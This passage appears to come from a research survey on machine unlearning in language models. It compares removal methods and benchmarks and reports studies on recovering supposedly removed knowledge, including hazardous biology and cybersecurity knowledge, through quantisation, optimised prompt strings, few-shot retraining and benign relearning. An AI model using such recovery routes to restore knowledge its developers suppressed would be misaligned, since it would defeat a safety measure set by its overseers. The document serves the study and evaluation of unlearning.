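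The choice of *b* matters because *p* is a product over all the tokens in the answer. For a 20-token answer, *p* falls to a tenth of *r* when each token loses only about 11% of its probability. A token that started at 0.99 would still be at 0.88, so the model could still recite the answer after most of the push had gone. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work and sets *b* to 0.1. The weight then reaches 0.18 only when each of the 20 tokens has fallen to about a third of its original probability. As *b* approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, so lowering *b* makes removal more thorough but raises the risk of collapse.

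NPO is gentler on the model than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that it removes the targeted data less strongly. NPO also depends on a good retain loss. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, the model kept more of its ability and forgot better. They suspect that the retain set preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model replies fluently with the wrong facts. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse.

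### Refusals and substitute answers

Another approach trains the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know", to questions in the forget set. This is ordinary training towards a target, so the updates shrink once the new answer is likely, and the model doesn't collapse in the same way.

However, the refusals can spread to other questions: in tests by Zhang and colleagues, models trained this way also claimed not to know the answers to commonsense questions. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that a refusal method preserved slightly more of the model's general ability than the paper's own method but made the model forget much less.

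In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl (2026) raise the more basic objection that a model must still know about a person to refuse questions about them. Anyone with the weights of an open model may be able to work out which answers the developer suppressed. The training also covers only the refusal itself, so if a prompt already contains the opening "His father was a", this loss does not train the model to avoid the old ending.

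A developer can instead train on substitutes that sound natural. In 2023, according to Lizzo and Heck, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich replaced expressions specific to the *Harry Potter* books with generic ones, then fine-tuned a model on the result. When the information is about a real person, substitutes can lead the model to generate false statements about them, such as a plausible but incorrect occupation or marriage. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this, since a model that has never learned a fact may still output a guess.

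### Scrambling the internal signals

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model instead of on its answers. The developer picks a layer and a random direction *u*, then trains the model so that every token of text on the unwanted topic produces the same meaningless vector there:

*forget loss* = average of |*h* − *c* × *u*|²

*retain loss* = average of |*h* − *h*₀|²

Here *h* is the vector the layer produces for a token, *c* sets the length of the target vector, and *h*₀ is the vector the original model produced. The standard version uses layer 7 and changes weights only in layers 5 to 7. The forget loss can't fall below zero, so it doesn't keep changing the weights indefinitely as gradient ascent does.

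RMU fails when the facts to remove and the facts to keep concern the same subject. If every question about a person produces the same vector, later layers can't distinguish questions about the person's occupation from questions about their major. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this with 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They tried to remove the occupations of 256 people and keep their majors. RMU cut accuracy on occupations to near the guessing rate of 12.5%, but accuracy on majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Trying other layers and settings didn't solve the problem.

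The paper's own method, PINT, kept 97% of the majors. It reduces the statistical dependence between the model's internal signals and the next token in the forget set. The signals can still differ from one another, as long as the right answer can no longer be predicted from them.

That result came under favourable conditions. Each fact had its own questions, and the team assigned jobs and majors so that knowing one didn't help predict the other. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a real biography, whose facts are connected, would be a harder test.

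### Subtracting a difference in weights

A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted material, measure how its weights changed, and move the original weights the other way:

*difference* = *fine-tuned weights* − *original weights*

*new weights* = *original weights* − *s* × *difference*

The number *s* sets how much the weights change. Researchers call the difference a task vector and have used it to reduce toxic and biased output. The method assumes that if adding the difference makes a model better at something, subtracting it makes the model worse at it. This assumption is most plausible for small changes, because the effect of a change depends on the current values of the weights.

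The basic version has no retain loss, so nothing protects other abilities. Fine-tuning a copy on insulting comments also trains it on slang and short sentences, so subtraction weakens those abilities too. Lizzo and Heck describe refinements that divide the change from fine-tuning into parts and subtract only those tied to the unwanted behaviour. Their own method, UNLEARN, estimates which part of the change also serves a similar task and does not subtract that part.

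### What a retain set protects

Suppose the man who wants his divorce forgotten is a bridge engineer. The developer writes 20 questions about the divorce as the forget set and uses random encyclopedia passages as the retain set. None of those passages mentions his colleagues, his employer or the design of suspension bridges. Unlearning could damage the model's knowledge of all three, and the retain loss would barely change.

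Adding questions about ten colleagues to the retain set would protect the model's knowledge of those ten and perhaps of others like them, but not necessarily of the employer's history. A better retain set would sample each kind of knowledge at risk, including the man's published work, his colleagues, his employer, the field and people with similar names. To build one, the developer has to guess in advance which knowledge unlearning will damage.

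In the invented-people experiment, the retain set covered the majors of only half the 256 people whose occupations the team removed. PINT kept 97% of the majors overall, so it must have kept at least about 94% of those outside the retain set. A retain set can therefore protect similar facts it doesn't contain, but RMU lost most such facts with the same retain set.

Developers also need to test the model on questions that weren't used during unlearning. The ability test in TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, includes questions from the retain set. In the comparison by Shkabrii and colleagues, the model trained with NPO scored higher on this test than the original model because it had trained on those answers. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* avoids this problem by setting aside 400 questions that the unlearning procedure never uses.

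The forget set is similarly limited because it covers only certain wordings. Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on related versions of each question, and all the methods generalised poorly. If a developer removes the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", the model should also fail when the question uses Charles's full name or asks who Prince William's father is. The team also wanted the model to fail on "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?", but a developer might reasonably want to remove only the family link and keep William's birthday.

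### Three benchmarks

In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. A second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, shows what ignorance looks like. For each question, the benchmark calculates

*truth ratio* = *average probability of wrong answers* / *probability of a reworded correct answer*

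after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios. Zhang and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning that the test found no clear difference. This is easier to achieve with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty, which may partly explain why more methods pass the smallest task. To measure retained ability, *TOFU* asks about the other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts.

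In MUSE, a benchmark that uses real text, a model has to forget either 889 BBC news articles or four of the *Harry Potter* books. The benchmark tests whether the model can still reproduce the wording, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in its training data. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) explains that the score on the last test should be close to zero, since a large value in either direction means the model has forgotten too little or too much. In the books task, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same series, so the model should still know facts such as who Harry Potter is.

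WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, including biology and cybersecurity. An unlearning method succeeds if the model scores no better than the 25% expected from guessing and keeps its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That target may be too strict, since even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 35% on multiple-choice questions. A method that lowers the score to 25% may therefore also be removing related knowledge or general test-taking skill.

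### Facts taught for the test

TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune a model on the content to be removed, while WMDP targets knowledge the model already had. With fine-tuning, researchers know exactly where a fact came from, and they need little compute to train the comparison model because they repeat only the fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues intended each of TOFU's fictional authors to represent a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

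The resemblance is limited. Zhang and colleagues trained on each author's 20 answers five times, just before unlearning. A single Wikipedia article may appear in a model's training data only a few times, among trillions of other tokens and long before training ends. In the Hubble experiments, one copy left almost no detectable memory. A well-known fact, by contrast, appears in many wordings and alongside much related knowledge.

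TOFU's facts are recently learned, well learned and largely isolated. They could be harder to remove than a real person's details because the model learned them well, or easier because unlearning only has to undo a recent change. To test this directly, researchers could teach one model a set of biographies in pretraining and another the same set by fine-tuning, until both answered equally well, and then apply the same unlearning method to each. The Hubble models could be used for the pretraining case, since their pretraining data included invented biographies.

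Shkabrii and colleagues tested removing individual pretraining examples, but not facts. They used an OLMo 2 model whose developers had added random noise to the numerical form of some training passages, leaving a trace that a statistical test can detect. The unlearning method PINT made the traces of 48 passages undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's ability to predict other text. The best competing method kept 63%. All 48 passages came from the last tenth of pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about passages seen earlier.

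### Removal and retained ability side by side

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU. The table shows six of them, along with the original model and a model that never trained on the targeted authors. A higher forgetting score means less knowledge of them, and a higher privacy score means outsiders find it harder to tell that the model once trained on the targeted authors.

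| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Never trained on the targets | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusals (IdkNLL) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The target forgetting score is 0.31, because a model that never learned the answers still assigns them some probability. Gradient ascent went far past this target, making the true answers so unlikely that it is clear someone removed them, which explains its very low privacy score. Refusal training removed little. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length and needs no original model for comparison, came closest to the target. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions,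 but with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

The table is more useful for identifying types of failure than for ranking the methods. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials of each method with different settings and chose among them without using the privacy scores. Some methods might have done better if stopped sooner. The team also found that combining the scores another way produced a very different ranking.

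Shkabrii and colleagues reduced this problem by running about 2,400 settings and recording the most ability each method kept at each level of forgetting. On MUSE's news articles, facts were much harder to remove than wording. No method lowered a model's score on questions about the articles to that of a model never trained on them without losing at least a third of the model's measured ability. PINT reduced word-for-word reproduction to that level while keeping 91% of measured ability, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU. *EvoMU* (2026) also reports that several methods stopped a model from reciting the *Harry Potter* books but badly damaged what it was supposed to retain.

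In the most encouraging result, PINT lowered the score of a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. But computer security is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a 10-point loss in that subject alone would lower an equally weighted average by about 0.2 points, which is the entire drop. Separate scores for the subjects closest to cybersecurity would show whether legitimate security knowledge survived.

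In July 2026, Bronec and Helcl wrote that every method that removes enough knowledge also significantly degrades the model. The 70B result, published that November, suggests their claim is too pessimistic for broad topics, at least when knowledge is measured by multiple-choice tests. The news results still support the claim for facts in particular documents.

### Removal across languages

A person who asks a company to remove a fact presumably wants it gone in every language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested unlearning on TOFU in ten languages and found that removal in one language had only a limited effect on the others. In sample outputs, gradient ascent with a retain loss, applied in English, also removed the knowledge in French, while NPO did not. Unlearning in Indonesian affected English more than unlearning in English affected Indonesian.

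Forgetting may have spread further with gradient ascent simply because that method did more damage overall. A fairer comparison would stop both methods at the same level of forgetting in English and then test the resulting models in French.

The obvious remedy is to translate the forget set. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) sets up tests of this in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, using any combination of them in the forget set. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also includes Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters, since a model might lose a fact in one script and keep it in another. Bronec and Helcl note that studies use different data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. They also describe an attempt to unlearn at a single layer whose signals seem independent of language. This should work better for facts a model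 learned in one language and can recall in others than for facts it learned separately in each.

### Use in released models

Researchers have released many unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues alone have published more than 450 models from their experiments, most of them unlearned. These models are meant for testing unlearning methods on information about invented authors, not for serving customers.

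For commercial assistants, Bronec and Helcl point instead to the filters that OpenAI and DeepSeek have used to check model output in their chat services. Such filters offer no protection once someone can download the model. These accounts don't show whether any company has used unlearning in a commercial product, and outsiders can't easily tell from a chat service's answers.

Ren and colleagues list model size and repeated removal requests among the obstacles to wider use of unlearning. A company would receive requests continually, and each round of unlearning starts from weights that earlier rounds have altered. Bronec and Helcl expect that companies will probably always need to retrain on cleaned data to guarantee removal and preserve a model's abilities. They see unlearning as a way to handle requests between retraining runs, so that companies can retrain less often.

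## Testing whether removed content is gone

Suppose a company uses unlearning to remove the fact of a man's divorce from its model, and the model then answers "I don't know" when a user asks about it. The model's weights may no longer hold the fact, or unlearning may only have trained it to refuse. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what their designers intended, with gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and refusal training and RMU as attempts at suppression. A method may not achieve what its designers intended, so researchers need tests that can distinguish removal from suppression.

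Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without referring to the model's answers. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that the correct year, and the year in all the training data, had been 1949. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the final weights would not be predictably different. In symbols, the mutual information between the answer *Y* and the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), is zero:

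*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Nobody can calculate whether removed content is gone from a large model, so researchers try to bring it back. If they succeed, and the test itself didn't supply the answer, the content was still in the model.

### Asking in other ways

The simplest tests rephrase the question, translate it or approach the fact through several steps. A model that doesn't answer whether the man is divorced might still give his former wife's name. The 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested generalised poorly to related questions like this. If such a question gets the answer without giving it away, an ordinary user could get it too.

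Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied six unlearning methods to three models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. To find which words in a question a model relies on, they removed each token in turn and measured how much the answer's probability changed. On questions about news articles, the unlearned models still relied on the original keywords for 70% of the answers they had kept, but for only 35% of those they had apparently forgotten.

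The team then added an instruction to each question to focus on the original keywords. On average, this restored 51% of the forgotten answers about news, 31% about the *Harry Potter* books and 54% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question restored 34%, 15% and 31%, respectively. Longer unlearning could make answers harder to recover, but the models then increasingly produced irrelevant or meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the content either stays recoverable or disappears only when the model breaks down more generally.

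The multiple-choice figure is the least convincing. The team tried different combinations of keywords for each question, and every attempt was another chance to guess correctly. Five independent guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time. The attempts were not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it could help explain why RMU's recovery rate was 63% on this test and only 10% on news and 14% on books. NPO's recovery rate of about 70% on news is harder to attribute to luck. Running the same procedure on a model that had never trained on the articles would show how many answers it finds by chance.

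### Reading the internal signals

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal signals. If a probe trained on other people correctly predicts from the signals at the man's name that he is divorced, the model still holds that information. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models after unlearning with RMU, although other methods can recover the content. This is likely because RMU scrambles these signals but leaves the weights in later layers unchanged.

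### Storing the weights at lower precision

Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, which is called quantisation. Each weight can take one of 16 values at 4 bits, or one of 256 at 8 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, 4-bit rounding cancels the change by rounding both numbers to 0, while 8-bit rounding keeps them distinct. Unlearning usually makes small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding can cancel most of them.

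The team tested gradient ascent and NPO on the news and book tasks of the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. In one case, rounding to 4 bits raised a model's score for reproducing the *Harry Potter* books from 13.0 to 75.6, or from 13% to 89% of the original model's score at the same precision.

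These results are strong evidence of suppression, because rounding uses no information about the books and so can't add knowledge of them to a model. The study also included a model fine-tuned without the books, and its score barely changed after rounding, from 14.3 to 13.6.

Larger changes to the weights should persist after rounding, but they can do more damage to the model. The team tried bigger updates to the parts of the model most closely connected with the forget set. With these updates, one model scored 4.8 instead of 33.7 on questions about the books at 4 bits, but it also scored 0.2 instead of 35.1 on a truthfulness test at full precision.

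Studies from 2026 confirm that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning, though some newer methods resist this better. *QUAIL* (2026) found that after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of weights still round to the same 4-bit value as before. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven methods on Llama 3 8B and found none that combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding. A newer method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) did better. After 4-bit rounding, the model's score on questions about the news articles it was meant to forget rose by 9.4 points, but only to 28.8, below the 35.4 of a model retrained without them. *KUDA* (2026) also reports forgetting that mostly holds at 4 bits, with some loss of general ability.

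Passing this test doesn't show that the content is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), 4-bit rounding, paraphrased questions and examples in the prompt all failed to restore anything in a model with 6 billion weights. The paper argues that once unlearning has disrupted a model this heavily, only tests that substantially change the weights can bring the content back.

### Training on some of the forgotten facts

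Deeb and Roger designed such a test around facts that are nearly useless for predicting one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They had a model unlearn the whole set, retrained it on four-fifths of the facts, and tested it on the last fifth. If accuracy on that last fifth rises, unlearning had probably hidden the facts rather than removed them, and the retraining reversed whatever was hiding the whole set.

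They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this figure. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would give from both scores, about 79% of the knowledge would have returned.

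The results were different for invented birthdays, which the team had taught by fine-tuning. The figure was below 35% for two of the three methods, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Unlearning therefore seems to remove recently taught facts more thoroughly than facts from pretraining, although the birthdays were the only fine-tuned dataset in the study. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach the facts just beforehand, may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

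Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find facts they knew to be present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the weights that had learned them stayed intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test might still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a separate place.

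Later work found similar weaknesses with less retraining. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights to 0% on the facts it was meant to forget. Retraining the model on a tenth of those facts raised its accuracy on the rest to more than 60% in the worst case.

### Training on unrelated text

Forgotten content can also return during later training that isn't meant to recover it, which researchers call benign relearning. Leaked test questions similarly regained their effect after clean post-training. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that benign relearning happens mainly when the new text is about the same subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the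 advantage of related text disappeared. In the *Harry Potter* task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the forgotten content about as well as text about the characters.

The form of the training questions mattered more than whether they contained the forgotten names. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tested whether it could give their full names. Training it on name questions about other authors restored the names more effectively than training it on other questions about the ten, even though only the questions about the ten contained the missing names. With gradient ascent at one setting, a few updates on the name questions restored the names, while training on the questions about the ten restored none.

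A name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is hard to guess, so these results are good evidence that the names were still in the weights. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. It also sped up forgetting and reduced the damage to other abilities.

### Whether a test teaches the answer

Training a model on related questions may teach it new information as well as reveal what it already knew. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests can't separate these effects. They discuss a well-known 2024 result in which RMU lowered a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from outside the forget set then raised it to 62.4%. The usual interpretation is that the model had kept the knowledge.

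To test that assumption, Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the benchmark's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other invented authors. The model could not have been recalling facts about them, so it must have learned patterns that the questions shared, perhaps in how the right and wrong options were written. A similar rise in an unlearned model would look like recovered memory.

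Prompts can also carry information. Some tests use software to search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. One such string had 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The test had about 1,300 four-option questions, and the model answered about 55% of them correctly. Specifying that many answers takes

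1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain every correct answer, but the researchers had found it using fewer than ten questions. Information about the other answers could have entered the string only through the models used in the search, and the calculation doesn't show that this happened.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test's answers until it had memorised them, used that model to find a string, and gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the memorising model, as the team suggests, or it may have helped the original model use knowledge it already had. Testing the string on a model that had never been trained on the subject would distinguish between these explanations.

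The results also depended on the answer format. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when it wrote out its answer. Similarly, further training restored the letter scores of models unlearned with NPO, but not their scores on the text of the answers. Some apparent recovery may therefore be a regained ability to pick letters. A test in one format can also miss knowledge that another would reveal.

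Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test adds, and report results in several formats. They still accept word-for-word memorisation as strong evidence that unlearning has failed.

The objection is serious for retraining tests with multiple-choice questions, including Deeb and Roger's results on pretrained facts. It hardly affects the recovery of unusual names from questions that don't contain them, or the quantisation results, since rounding adds no information about the forgotten text. Deeb and Roger anticipated part of the objection by putting a model that had never learned the invented birthdays through the same retraining. That model scored at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught little about those facts. They had no comparable model for the facts from pretraining.

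### A model that never learned the content

As with forgetting during later training, the remedy is to give the same test to a model that never trained on the content. The invented figures in the table show how five models' accuracy on held-out facts might change as researchers retrain them on other facts from the forget set.

| Retraining steps (invented data) | Original model | Never trained on the content | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B | Unlearned model C |
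|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 | 61% | 28% | 48% | 29% | 25% |
| 100 | 62% | 35% | 58% | 36% | 27% |
| 500 | 63% | 44% | 61% | 45% | 31% |

Without the control, model B's rise from 26% to 45% would look like a failure of unlearning. But the model that never trained on the content improves just as much, so the retraining itself accounts for the rise. Model A improves much faster than the control and must have kept something. The share of the knowledge that was hidden is roughly

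*hidden share* = (*unlearned* − *control*) / (*original* − *control*)

After 20 steps this is (48 − 28) / (61 − 28), or about 61%, for model A and 3% for model B. The comparison is clearest after short retraining, because the control eventually catches up with the original. Model C learns more slowly than a model that starts with no knowledge of the subject, which suggests general damage instead of a clean removal.

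Experiments on image classifiers show how much it can matter to compare an unlearned model with one that never trained on the removed content. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) removed one class of handwritten digits and then refitted the model's last layer on all the digits. After refitting, the original model recognised the removed class 97.5% of the time and a model trained without that class 95.3%, so a high score on this test is almost no evidence that information about the class remained. In another test, which mapped each model's internal signals onto those of the original, the model trained without the class scored 58.6%, while six approximate unlearning methods scored between 84% and 97%. That is good evidence that these methods had left some information about the class in the model. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a relearning procedure raised accuracy on a missing class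 from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, even in models that had never trained on it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that retraining a large language model from scratch as a control is computationally infeasible. But some suitable controls already exist, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Researchers could also unlearn the invented biographies from one Hubble model and use its counterpart, trained without them, as the control.

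### Newer methods on the same tests

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test with newer methods. They found that unlearning mostly changes a model's internal signals along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Training on almost any similar text pushes the signals back along those directions, often reversing more than 90% of the change. They therefore concentrated unlearning on the less dominant directions.

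The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous cybersecurity questions. MLP breaking disrupts the output of the model's feed-forward networks. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the dominant directions from each update. MCU is the team's own technique.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
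| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The results in the last two rows are far better than any Deeb and Roger found for pretrained facts. Most of the gain comes from CIR, and MCU makes little difference without it. A control model would show whether the remaining rise of 5.7 points comes from hidden knowledge or from practice with the questions. The results come from a fixed test, and stronger retraining could recover more.

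Other studies give reason for caution. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, and none prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. In *BLADE* (2026), both the new method and a competing method showed weaker forgetting after one pass of training on the forget set. That training also teaches the answers directly, so the result needs a control. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes one, a model retrained without the TOFU facts to be forgotten. Models unlearned with the paper's method relearned those facts more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusals, but faster than the control.

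Resistance to relearning can also indicate damage, as with model C in the invented example. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares how much unlearning changes a model's internal processing of the target material and of general material. Models in which mainly the processing of the target had changed recovered easily, and the one trained with RMU regained 27 percentage points. The paper treats large changes in the processing of general material as a sign that a model has collapsed rather than that it truly resists relearning.

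### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

If traces of the content survive in the old weights, a developer could discard those weights and keep only the model's behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a new model to match the output probabilities of an unlearned one.

In an idealised test of removal, researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model had kept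 something that its outputs did not show, so even a near-perfect match in behaviour doesn't prove removal.

The fresh model starts with no knowledge of Korean and can learn only from the teacher's predictions. If unlearning has removed useful information about Korean from those predictions, the fresh model can learn little of the language from them. Subliminal learning shows that probabilities can carry hidden traits, but the slow relearning suggests that little Korean passed this way.

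Real unlearning methods produce less perfect teachers. Lee and colleagues tried three of them on Korean and on arithmetic, where they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Distillation slowed relearning in every case. It worked least well for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. In a different set-up, *DUET* (2026) found that copying the full behaviour of a model damaged by gradient ascent led to poor forgetting and poor general knowledge.

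Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

*damaged weights* = (1 − *α*) × *unlearned weights* + *α* × *β* × *random noise*

When *α* = 0, the weights don't change, and when *α* and *β* are both 1, the model starts from scratch. A larger *α* slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. The compute saving is modest, but the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. If a company already plans to distil a model into a cheaper one, unlearning beforehand would add little cost.

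The evidence is weaker for a model closer to practical use. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, with *α* set to 0.25. Relearning was slower in all the configurations they tested, but MMLU scores were on average 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. There seems to be no published replication with a larger model. The experiments also targeted whole skills or subjects, so they don't show whether distillation would remove a single fact such as the divorce. The teacher's predictions about the man's family might still reveal it.
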